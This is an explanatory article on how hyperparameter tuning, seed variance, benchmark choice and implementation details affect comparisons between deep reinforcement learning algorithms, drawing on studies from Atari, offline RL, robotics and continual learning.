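SimPLe's designers had tuned Rainbow for the comparison by trying 12 configurations on a single game, Pong, in runs of up to 1 million steps, ten times the length of the test. The best configuration started learning after 20,000 steps and then made one update every four steps, as the original Rainbow did. Over 100,000 steps, an agent with these settings learns nothing during the first fifth of the run and makes only about 20,000 updates.

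van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, changed three of Rainbow's settings. Their version started learning after 1,600 steps, made an update at every step, and looked 20 steps ahead when computing targets instead of 3. That gives about 98,000 updates. This agent, later known as Data-Efficient Rainbow or DER, reached SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, was about 25% ahead after 100,000, and did better on 17 of the 26 games. They had not searched thoroughly and thought that further tuning would improve it again.

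*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) reports a similar experiment using Rainbow with eight updates per step. This version of Rainbow beat SimPLe on 13 games and lost on 13, and its median score was more than 10 percentage points higher. It finished training in under a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe needed more than three weeks. On Freeway, which had been SimPLe's most impressive result, Kielak's Rainbow scored 25, compared with 16.7 for SimPLe and 0.1 for the Rainbow baseline in the SimPLe paper.

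Kielak also checked Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that learns from whole episodes, starting at the end. It had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN that updated at every step on only 14. Tossing a coin for each game would produce 14 or more wins about a third of the time, and 20 or more about once in 500 attempts.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues help explain why the tuning on Pong failed. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents, DER and DrQ(ε), and trained both for 100,000 steps and again for 10 million. The ranking of hyperparameter values mostly did not carry over from the short runs to the long ones, even with the same agent and games. The update period and Adam's ε were among the settings that most needed retuning. Adam is the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, and its ε is a tiny constant meant to prevent division by numbers close to zero,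 so few people would think of tuning it.

Good hyperparameter values also differ from game to game, as the THC scores showed. SimPLe's designers tuned Rainbow on a different game from most of those in the test and with a different run length, so their search was a poor guide to what Rainbow could do. Many researchers tune on three to five games and then report results on the full suite, which carries the same risk.

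### Specialised methods in games with hidden information

In some fields, researchers have had theoretical reasons to expect the baseline to fail, and so little reason to tune it. One example is games with hidden information, such as poker, where an agent that trains against itself can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it may learn to play rock, then paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper. Researchers therefore adapted methods from game theory that provably converge in small games. Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. Double oracle trains against the best mixture of earlier policies, and counterfactual regret minimisation reduces the agent's regret separately at each decision point. In papers on these methods, PPO was usually the losing baseline.

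Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that PPO had lost because of its settings. They scored agents by exploitability, which is the average return of an opponent that plays the best response to the agent's policy and takes each side half the time. An exploitability of zero means no opponent can do better than break even. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

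Exact exploitability is hard to compute in large games, so earlier papers used tiny games or head-to-head matches, which can give circular results where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exploitability quickly and exactly for five larger games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see the opponent's moves. They then did about 7,000 training runs with 350 configurations, using more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

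None of the four specialised methods outperformed the three generic ones, which were PPO, a close relative called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent, which comes from research on these games but works like an ordinary policy gradient method. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier baselines did so badly partly because researchers expected PPO to fail, and partly because the circular results of head-to-head matches made it hard to tell a better configuration from a worse one. They add that a search around PPO's usual values would have missed the good settings, since magnetic mirror descent works well with a much stronger reward for random behaviour than agents normally need in single-player tasks.

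This is stronger evidence than the Atari comparisons because Rudolph and colleagues ran both groups of algorithms themselves and measured the quantity that the specialised methods are designed to minimise. But it applies only to games small enough for that quantity to be calculated exactly.

### What a tuned baseline proves

When a retuned baseline catches up with a new algorithm, the original comparison no longer supports the new idea, because it compared a well-tuned algorithm with a badly tuned one. But this result does not show that the idea adds nothing.

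In the Atari case, Van Hasselt and colleagues and Kielak compared their new versions of Rainbow with SimPLe's published scores, and neither tried to find better settings for SimPLe. A fair test would give both algorithms the same tuning budget. The two algorithms also do well on different games, despite their similar averages. SimPLe scored about 62,600 on Crazy Climber, compared with 21,300 for Kielak's Rainbow, and 12.8 on Pong, compared with 1.3. Kielak's Rainbow scored 6,459 on Hero, compared with SimPLe's 2,657, and 605 on Kangaroo, compared with 51. If the world model contributed nothing beyond extra updates, one would expect the two agents to do well on more of the same games.

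Kielak draws a stronger conclusion, that the newer methods' gains came from making more updates on each piece of data and not from the methods themselves. The experiment can't quite show this, because two agents can reach the same score for different reasons, and Kielak also changed the exploration schedule, the target-network interval and the point at which learning starts. It does show that an agent that needs much less computation does about as well on average, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

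Van Hasselt and colleagues have a better case against one particular use of world models, because they explained in advance why it shouldn't help. An agent that stores and replays its past experience has, in effect, a perfect model of the situations it has already seen. If a learned model only generates extra training data from those same situations, that data can at best be as good as the real experience, and the model's errors can make it worse. Rainbow's results matched this prediction.

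They also identified uses of a learned model to which the argument doesn't apply, such as planning ahead to choose the next action. In a small maze with four rooms, an agent that searched further ahead with a learned model needed fewer steps to complete its episodes. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) describes a later agent for the same Atari test that learns to predict its own internal representations of future states, whereas SimPLe predicted whole images.

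A tie is more informative when both sides have been properly tuned. In the study by Rudolph and colleagues, where they were, the tie is evidence against the specialised methods, at least in games of that size. A lead that remains after equal tuning, like that of PPO's loss function on Humanoid and Ant, is much better evidence for an idea than the table in the original paper.

### Separating tuning gains from chance

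Even a comparison with equal tuning can give the wrong answer if it uses too few seeds. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. That figure averages the test over the whole of training, so it is only a rough guide, but the curves were clearly far apart. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some of those papers reported only their best few runs.

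Tuning makes the problem worse, because a search picks out lucky results. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good configurations, each with an average return of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500 between runs. With five seeds each, the averages will have a standard deviation of about 220. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of the 20 will be, on average, about 420 points above the true value. If the researcher tuned a new algorithm this way and ran an equally good baseline only with its default settings, they would report a gain of about 21% where none exists. Running the chosen configuration again with new seeds, as Patterson and colleagues recommend, removes this error.

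Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much identical agents differ by training PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. On one pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed completely, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

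They therefore describe the spread by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, divided by the range of possible or observed scores on the task. Many papers instead report a confidence interval for the mean, which gets narrower as runs are added, while the spread between runs stays the same. The interval helps to decide whether one algorithm is better on average, but somebody who can train only one agent needs to know the spread.

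Tanaka and Mahmood also ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games for 50 million steps. The averages over the five games, as percentages of the score range, were:

| Statistic | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 11.1 | 48.8 |
| Median | 23.2 | 56.7 |
| 95th percentile | 28.4 | 63.2 |
| Spread (5th to 95th percentile) | 17.4 | 14.3 |

Rainbow's nearly worst runs beat DQN's nearly best ones, so luck with random seeds can't explain its lead. Tuning might still explain part of it, because the experiment used only one configuration for each agent. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, just replacing DQN's original optimiser with Adam improves it significantly.

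Other differences between agents are much smaller than the spread across seeds. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two agents that plan with a learned world model, had median scores that averaged 39.8% and 40.7% of the maximum over 48 control tasks. On the 21 tasks that Tanaka and Mahmood used to compare spreads, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles averaged 12 points for TD-MPC and 18 points for TD-MPC2, so the older agent is more predictable. For a user who trains a single agent, the seed will usually matter more than the choice between these two algorithms.

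### How often papers report their settings

Readers can't check a baseline if the paper doesn't report its settings. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security, for example to detect intrusions or find vulnerabilities in websites. Two reviewers read each paper.

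| What the reviewers looked for | Missing | Partial | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters and network design | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Several training runs, with an analysis of their variation | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Evidence that gains come from the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 33 |

The problem in the last row is especially common in applied work. Researchers who build their own environment also decide what the agent can see and do, and a powerful set of actions may produce good results even without much learning. Comparing the agent with one that acts at random in the same environment would reveal this. Of the 15 papers that fell short on this point, six acknowledged the problem but did not try to separate the effect of the environment's design from the effect of learning.

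McFadden and colleagues also tested how much the missing information could matter. They trained PPO to defend a simulated computer network, using a popular library's default settings and three variants that each changed either the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping threshold. After 2.5 million steps, with 20 runs per version, the four versions performed very differently. Those with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving, so longer training could have changed the ranking.

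The review covers only one applied field, and the rates may be lower in research on the algorithms themselves. Within that field, its counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the reviewers selected papers from leading venues or with many citations and gave the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous.

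## Does the best algorithm stay the best when the tasks or the tuning budget change?

An algorithm can win a fair comparison on one benchmark and still lose when researchers add or remove tasks or try more configurations. The largest study of this problem is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, from September 2026. Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly one million GPU-hours.

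All ten algorithms train the agent on a fixed set of recorded observations and actions, usually with rewards, without letting it act in the environment. This is useful when trial and error would be expensive, slow or unsafe. Some of the algorithms imitate the recorded behaviour, while others use the rewards to try to improve on it.

| Algorithm | How it uses the data |
|---|---|
| BC (behaviour cloning) | Copies the recorded actions |
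| BCP | Copies actions from the higher-scoring episodes only |
| BCQ | Estimates the value of actions, but considers only those similar to the recorded ones |
| CQL | Estimates the value of actions and deliberately keeps the estimates low |
| IQL | Learns values without evaluating any action that is missing from the data |
| ReBRAC | Extends TD3 with penalties for departing from the recorded actions |
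| DT (Decision Transformer) | Predicts the next action from past events and a desired return |
| ACT, VQ-BeT, Diffusion Policy | Copy short sequences of actions |

Half of the datasets come from 57 Atari games, one per game, and each contains 100,000 steps recorded from a trained PPO agent. The other 57 cover continuous-control tasks, in which simulated bodies walk, cross mazes, handle objects or work in a kitchen. BC, BCP, BCQ, CQL and DT ran on both halves, and the other five algorithms ran only on the continuous-control datasets.

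### How JumpStart scores and ranks algorithms

For most pairs of an algorithm and a dataset, the researchers trained 200 configurations. They drew some at random and chose others with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which compares the settings of good and bad earlier trials and samples more settings like those of the good ones. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes in the environment.

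A normalised score of 0 matches random actions, and a score of 1 matches the average return in the dataset. A policy can score well above 1 if a half-trained agent produced the data. The researchers combine the scores using the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below 1, with no credit for scores above 1. For scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, the gap is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.23.

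Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that measures how closely two leaderboards agree. It is the number of pairs of algorithms that both leaderboards put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, so if 36 are in the same order and 9 are in opposite orders, τ is 0.6. It ranges from −1 for reversed leaderboards to 1 for identical ones.

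### Rankings at different tuning budgets

The researchers ran the original code for BCQ, CQL, DT, IQL and ReBRAC with the published settings or tuning advice, then compared the results with their own tuned versions. On the 49 datasets in both sets of results, BCQ ranked above IQL before tuning and below it afterwards, by both IQM and optimality gap. The tuned versions used a different software library, so part of the change may come from the code. Retuned baselines have also overturned published rankings in online learning.

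The researchers then compared smaller searches with the full search to see how many trials were needed to get the same results. In continuous control, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. One likely reason is that the top algorithms have such similar scores. On the 28 MuJoCo locomotion datasets, seven of the ten algorithms have an IQM between 1.017 and 1.035, so a small gain from a few more trials can change their order.

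On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. That ranking was easier to settle because it included only five algorithms and one of them, BCQ, was far behind, with an IQM of 0.05 compared with at least 0.84 for the others.

Scores also varied more across configurations than across seeds. For each algorithm and dataset, the researchers trained a configuration at the 95th percentile with five seeds. Configurations caused more variation than seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. Extra seeds therefore can't make up for a search that tried too few configurations.

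The size of this effect depends on how wide the search is. JumpStart's learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, which almost guarantees some very bad runs. Within the best quarter of configurations, settings and seeds caused about the same amount of variation, so seeds still matter a lot when researchers compare two well-tuned algorithms.

The number of trials can decide which algorithm scores best. An earlier paper, *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021), uses another group's published results to calculate the expected score from picking a few trained policies at random, trying them in the environment and keeping the best. The table gives some of its figures for Hopper. CRR and BREMEN are two other algorithms that learn from recorded data.

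| Algorithm | 1 policy tried | 3 policies | 8 policies | All policies | Configurations trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

The "all policies" column, normally the only one a paper would report, compares the best of 30 CQL policies with the best of 3 BC policies, and CQL leads by a wide margin. Someone who could test only three policies would do slightly better with BC. CRR and BREMEN also change places at a budget of eight. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave BC, CQL and a third algorithm equal search budgets on finance, energy and industrial control tasks, and BC was still competitive when few trials were available.

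In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic by counting episodes instead of policies, because a single episode gives only a noisy estimate of a policy's quality. They sampled configurations from the ranges in each algorithm's original paper and picked eight trained policies at a time. A selection procedure then ran the policies one episode at a time, and they recorded the true average score of whichever policy looked best so far.

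No algorithm did consistently well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was the best for at least one number of tuning episodes on five of them, and IQL on four. Three algorithms that train on a learned model of the environment ranked sixth or lower out of ten, and did not beat BC, on every dataset outside locomotion. Their original evaluations covered only MuJoCo tasks.

Testing more policies sometimes led to a worse choice. On Hopper, some ReBRAC policies had a mediocre average but occasionally an excellent episode. With only one episode per policy, the procedure was more likely to select one of these as it tried more policies.

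### Rankings on different sets of tasks

ACT has the best overall score on JumpStart's 57 continuous-control datasets, but it leads in only two of the suite's five collections. The table shows the IQM of three of the algorithms in each collection.

| Collection | Datasets | ACT | BCQ | BCP | Highest IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged body in a maze) | 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 | ACT |
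| Adroit (a robot hand) | 12 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.69 | DT |
| Kitchen (a robot arm) | 3 | 2.13 | 0.16 | 1.69 | ACT |
| PointMaze (a moving point in a maze) | 8 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.22 | BCQ |
| MuJoCo (mostly locomotion) | 28 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.03 | IQL |

Some of these leads are uncertain. On PointMaze, BCQ scores 0.28 with a confidence interval of about ±0.26. ACT's large leads over BCQ on AntMaze and Kitchen are much clearer, and the two algorithms would look quite similar on a benchmark without those nine datasets.

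To measure the effect of benchmark composition, the researchers drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often an algorithm other than ACT came first by both IQM and optimality gap. This happened in 24.7% of subsets with 10 datasets, 23.8% with 12, 20.8% with 15 and 15.5% with 20. With 25 datasets the rate was about 10%. Many papers use benchmarks about as large as these subsets. The Decision Transformer paper, for example, used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for continuous control.

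One of these subsets, with 10 datasets, puts DT clearly first, and another, with 12, does the same for BCQ. A researcher who wanted a particular winner could therefore find a benchmark of normal size to support it. The rates for random subsets probably understate how often the winner would change on entirely new tasks, because each subset is part of the full suite it is compared with, and the two must agree more as the subset grows.

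Rankings also differed with the source of the recorded data. The researchers sorted the continuous-control datasets into five groups: human demonstrations, trained agents, scripted controllers, imitations of earlier data, and a mixture of planners and trained agents. The average τ between two groups' rankings was about 0.17. For random groups of the same sizes, it was about 0.26, so most of the disagreement comes from the small size of the groups, and the source of the data adds a little.

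BC's reputation depends on the comparison. It often finished near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but after tuning it came closer to the middle in continuous control. On Atari, BCP had the highest IQM (0.99) and plain BC the second highest (0.95). These two methods are the simplest in the study and use the least compute. The Atari data suit them because a trained agent produced every episode, and a good copy of that agent scores about 1.

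If the best algorithm depends on the task, it may be possible to predict it from the task's properties. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to recommend three algorithms based on a dataset's properties, such as its source and the length of its episodes. They tested it on families of environments that they had left out of its training. Its three recommendations included the best algorithm for 63% of the datasets, compared with 47% for the three algorithms with the highest average scores on the other families. On average, the best of its three recommendations scored 0.03 below the best algorithm, compared with 0.09 for the best of the fixed three.

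### Default settings from other tasks

Software libraries usually provide one default configuration for each algorithm. The JumpStart researchers used their searches to build better ones:

1. For each algorithm, take the best 10% of trials in every environment except the ones reserved for testing.
2. Pool these trials and take the median value of each numerical setting. For settings without an order, such as the type of policy, take the most common choice.
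3. Use the resulting configuration in the test environments without any further tuning.

They tried this with BC, BCQ, CQL, DT, IQL and ReBRAC on 25 environments, reserving five at a time.

| Configuration | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning in the test environment | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The transferred defaults recovered half of the gain from full tuning. The method works because good values for a setting often overlap between environments. For each setting, the researchers estimated the range that contained 80% of the good values in a held-out environment. The transferred value fell inside this range 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm. The library defaults did so 33% to 63% of the time, and values drawn at random from the search space 52% to 63%, so for some algorithms the library default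 was a worse guess than a random value.

The other half of the gain is harder to get without searching in the new environment. The method picks each setting separately, but settings interact. If half of the good trials combine a high learning rate with one critic and the other half combine a low learning rate with four critics, the medians could give a combination that works badly.

The most important setting also changes between tasks. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. In continuous control, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ and the network width mattered most for DT. For ACT, the learning rate usually mattered most, but on some datasets it was the number of actions ACT carries out before predicting again.

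### Tuning without access to the environment

Full tuning in JumpStart relies on information that users of recorded data often lack. For each algorithm and dataset, the search tested up to 200 policies for 100 episodes each in the target environment, or up to 20,000 episodes in total. Someone who can run that many episodes could often train an agent there directly. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that selecting policies this way breaks the assumption behind learning from recorded data and is often infeasible. They found that researchers can rank policies reliably from the recorded data alone if they choose the algorithm and value estimator carefully.

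The tuned IQM of 0.93 is what the algorithms can reach with plenty of testing. A user without access to the environment could expect something closer to the transferred defaults' 0.70, at least on tasks similar to JumpStart's. The rankings also compare algorithms after a search that many users couldn't carry out. Jackson and colleagues point out that many papers in this field tune in the target environment without reporting how much, so their scores often can't be compared.

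JumpStart also includes no online learning, in which agents explore and collect their own data. It therefore provides no direct evidence about PPO, Rainbow or MR.Q, the agent that Fujimoto and colleagues ran on 118 environments with one configuration. The evidence on online agents comes from smaller studies.

### From the mathematical problem to the code

Researchers usually define an algorithm for an abstract decision problem with states, actions and rewards, then test it on a benchmark such as Atari. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Pablo Samuel Castro of Google DeepMind argues that papers need to state how each part of the abstract problem corresponds to the code, because these choices can change the results.

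On Atari, an agent may have all 18 joystick actions or only those that have an effect in the game, such as the 8 in Phoenix. Most software libraries use the smaller set by default. Losing a life ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but not in Dopamine and Gymnasium. Two researchers who run DQN on the same game with different libraries may therefore be training on different problems without knowing it.

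Castro trained DQN with five seeds per version and found that its scores could change greatly with the set of actions, the treatment of lost lives, how many frames each action lasts and how many frames the agent sees at once. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Because the experiments used only DQN, they don't show whether these choices would change which of two algorithms scores higher.

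The discount factor creates a similar problem. Agents learn to maximise discounted rewards, but papers report the undiscounted score. Suppose an agent can have 10 points now or 20 points after 100 steps. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 values the later reward at about 7 points, so it takes the 10. An agent trained with 0.997 values it at about 15, so it waits. The second agent gets the higher reported score, although both made the best choice for their training objectives. Castro recommends that papers state both the discount factor used in training and the one used for scoring.

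Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that the ranking could change completely with the subset. The large lead that Tanaka and Mahmood measured for Rainbow on five games therefore may not hold on another five.

### Two versions of the same robot

Algorithm rankings can change even between two versions of the same task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The Gym version ends the episode when the robot falls. In the DeepMind Control version, the robot has an extra joint and the episode continues after a fall. A fallen robot earns nothing until it gets up, so the agent receives rewards less often.

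Voelcker and colleagues ran three algorithms with 30 seeds each, keeping the hyperparameters the same in the Gym and DeepMind Control versions. SAC learns without a model of the environment, while MBPO and ALM add a learned model to SAC. In Gym, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. In DeepMind Control, they earned no reward at all, while SAC struggled but still learned something. Researchers who tested only one version could conclude that a learned model helps or that it hurts, depending on which version they used.

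The researchers suspected that ending episodes early made the Gym version easier, so they also tried Gym without early termination. MBPO then did worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before. Early termination therefore doesn't explain ALM's failure, though the extra joint or the different rewards still could.

All three algorithms were first published with results on the Gym version, so their settings may fit it. Voelcker and colleagues tried a moderate amount of tuning on the DeepMind Control version, and it didn't help MBPO or ALM, though a larger search might. Not every agent with a learned model fails there, since TD-MPC2 does well.

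They found a similar effect with DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of distinct behaviours without any reward. It had learned various ways of moving on the Gym version, but on the DeepMind Control version most of its behaviours were different ways of lying still. Distinct poses are enough to satisfy DIAYN's objective, and because the episode didn't end early when the robot fell over, nothing discouraged it from falling.

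### Moving a trained agent to another simulator

Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, studied a different kind of change, in which a trained agent moves to a new environment and doesn't learn there. They trained PPO, A2C (a simpler relative of PPO), DDPG and SAC on four tasks in MuJoCo and tested the agents in PyBullet, a simulator that calculates contact between objects differently. They also did the reverse. In total they trained 9,600 agents, with 100 configurations per algorithm, task and direction, and three seeds per configuration.

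They calculated the gap between each agent's scores in the first and second simulators. They then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the factors behind it, to estimate how much each setting contributed to the gap. The learning rate and the discount factor usually had the largest effects. Lower discount factors tended to give smaller gaps for all four algorithms, as did higher learning rates for PPO, A2C and DDPG.

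The analysis predicted that A2C with a high learning rate and a discount factor of about 0.82 would transfer best, and that SAC with a low learning rate and a discount factor of about 0.99 would transfer worst. In the runs closest to the A2C configuration, agents scored an average of 133 points more in the new simulator. The runs closest to the SAC configuration lost an average of 1,224 points.

These results don't show that A2C is the better choice for the second simulator, because an agent that learned very little can also have a small gap. An agent that scores 5,000 in MuJoCo and 3,000 in PyBullet has a gap of 2,000, while one that scores 100 in both has a gap of zero. The first is still far better in PyBullet. This may explain part of SAC's poor result. SAC's gap in one HalfCheetah run was 5,175, which suggests that it had learned the task well in MuJoCo. The agents also trained for only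 100,000 steps, and a discount factor of 0.82 gives a reward ten steps away only about 14% of its value, so the A2C agents may have learned less. Comparing scores in the second simulator would show which algorithm and settings a user should choose.

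## What does tuning to each task cost, and when is it worth it?

Good settings for one task are often poor for another, so a researcher with a new task can usually raise the score by searching again. The search takes computing time, and on a physical system it also takes working hours, wears out equipment and risks accidents. If the agent later faces conditions the search did not cover, its tuned score may be a poor guide to how well it will do.

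### Computing time

Tuning can take up much of an ordinary paper's computing. In *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, for example, Miller, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to find a ball, bounce it, or rotate two balls in one hand, using joint readings and on/off touch sensors but no cameras. They added learning objectives to PPO, such as predicting the robot's own future internal representations. These objectives change what the rest of the network learns from, so settings that suit plain PPO may not suit the other versions. They therefore searched for settings separately for every combination of method and task.

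Seven experiments on each of three tasks required 21 searches. Each search tried 20 configurations of up to eight settings and took about 50 hours. Training with five seeds took another 10 hours for each chosen configuration. The searches took 1,050 of the 1,260 total hours, and only 105 of the 525 training runs produced the results that the paper compares.

These searches were modest, since 20 trials can cover only a small part of the possible combinations of eight settings. Skipping them would have saved five-sixths of the time, but the comparison might have favoured whichever method happened to suit the default settings.

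With the same 20 candidates, finding one shared configuration per method would have taken as many runs as tuning to each task, because each candidate would still have had to run on all three tasks. The shared configuration would save runs on a fourth task, where somebody could use it without any search.

### Trials on physical systems

Searches like these depend on the simulator. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, point out that tuning exploits a simulator in two ways: the researcher can restart from the beginning for every configuration and discard the trials that went badly. Neither is possible at a water treatment plant. If a bad learning rate makes the agent overdose the water with chemicals for a week, the researcher can't undo that week, and the next configuration starts from the state it left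 behind. Similarly, a doctor can't return a patient to the state they were in before a failed treatment.

A hyperparameter search on a physical system can take too long to be practical even when nothing breaks. Some systems act only once every five minutes, and at that pace a single trial of a million steps would take nine and a half years. *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hakhverdyan, 2024) argues that the usual evaluations don't show how much data the search used. An agent that learns a task in 100,000 steps after a search of 10 million steps has used 10.1 million steps in total.

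The obvious way to avoid tuning on every task is to tune on one and keep the settings for similar ones. Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, using a simple driving simulator where a PPO agent had to learn four kinds of parking that differed only in the angle of the space. They tuned the agent by random search on perpendicular parking, then trained it for 500,000 steps on each kind in turn.

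| Kind of parking | Result with the settings from perpendicular parking |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 100% success |
| Diagonal, 25° | 100% success |
| Diagonal, 50° | 100% success |
| Parallel | The agent did not learn the task |

Nolle and colleagues had tuned both the reward function and the hyperparameters for perpendicular parking, and they had to change both for parallel parking. Even with a new reward, the agent needed a different learning rate, more stored experience, larger batches and longer training. Searching over only the reward or only the hyperparameters would not have found a working setup, which makes this kind of failure hard to diagnose.

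The order of training may also have played a part. When training ran in reverse order, starting with parallel parking, the agent learned none of the four tasks, so what a network learns first can hinder what it learns later. The experiment is small, with five runs in one simulator, but it shows that tasks that look almost identical to a person can need different settings. On a real car, each failed configuration could have caused a series of crashes.

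Engineers can sometimes replace live trials with recorded data. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) tests this with a year of sensor readings from a plant. The researchers trained an agent to predict the readings using the first six months of data. They used the other six months to build a simple simulator, which finds the most similar recorded situations and replays what happened next. They then used the simulator to choose the learning rate for the agent's further training. This method is easiest for an agent that only makes predictions. An agent that controls the plant could take actions that aren't in the records, and the simulator would have little basis for predicting their effects.

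### Tuning over an agent's whole lifetime

Even a search that takes almost no compute can give misleading results. Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that keep learning for as long as they run, in environments that may change. *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the standard practice of testing every configuration for the agent's full lifetime and then reporting the best. On Atari, for example, researchers try each configuration for 200 million frames and report results on the same number of frames.

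The objection to tuning over the whole run is that it gives the designer knowledge of the future. Suppose the environment changes every 10,000 steps for 10 million steps. A search over the whole run will select settings that cope with those particular changes, so the agent will look adaptable. Someone who turns on a cooling system's controller in January can't choose its learning rate based on how it will perform in August.

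An earlier version of the paper, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024), sets out an alternative:

1. Choose a lifetime of n steps and a small percentage k.
2. Run every configuration for only the first k percent of the lifetime, and pick the best, for example by its score in the last tenth of that period.
3. Fix that configuration and run it for all n steps with several seeds.

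With a lifetime of 10 million steps and k = 1, the designer sees 100,000 steps.

Mesbahi and colleagues tested DQN this way on two small tasks. In Non-stationary Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. In Continuing Cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the rules never change. On both tasks, the agent tuned on 1% of its lifetime learned quickly, but its performance collapsed after the first 100,000 steps. This happened with all three criteria they used to pick the best configuration. In Jelly Bean World, a large grid where the rewards for some items switch between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, DQN did better at first and worse over its lifetime even with k = 20.

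SAC controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for 500,000 steps and then run for another 500,000. With settings tuned on 1% of this lifetime, SAC learned walking more quickly than with its default settings, but then learned almost nothing about running.

The chosen settings help explain the collapses. Short searches favoured fast learning and little exploration. In Catch, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. In Cart-pole, the short search selected a 1% rate of random actions, compared with 10% for the full search. SAC's short search selected a memory of 10,000 past transitions, compared with the default of 1 million. These are sensible choices for an agent that has to do well within 100,000 steps. DQN's lifetime performance on Catch and Cart-pole improved as Mesbahi and colleagues raised k from 1 to 100.

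Less tuning gives worse results, as expected. More usefully, it also reveals differences between algorithms that don't appear under lifetime tuning. According to the 2025 version, all the algorithms succeeded equally under lifetime tuning, but those designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when tuning covered only a fraction of the lifetime. That could explain why progress in the field has looked so mixed.

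No single remedy worked everywhere. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, was the most reliable addition to DQN on Cart-pole but one of the weakest in Jelly Bean World. Penalising weights that drift far from their starting values worked best for DQN in Jelly Bean World but made SAC worse.

The protocol limits each tuning run to one percent of the agent's lifetime, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. The values listed for DQN on Catch make 960 combinations. If the search covered all of them with ten seeds each, it used 960 million steps, or 96 times the agent's lifetime. Mesbahi and colleagues say they mean the protocol as a way to evaluate agents, not to tune them. Someone tuning an agent for a real plant would still need a search that takes fewer steps.

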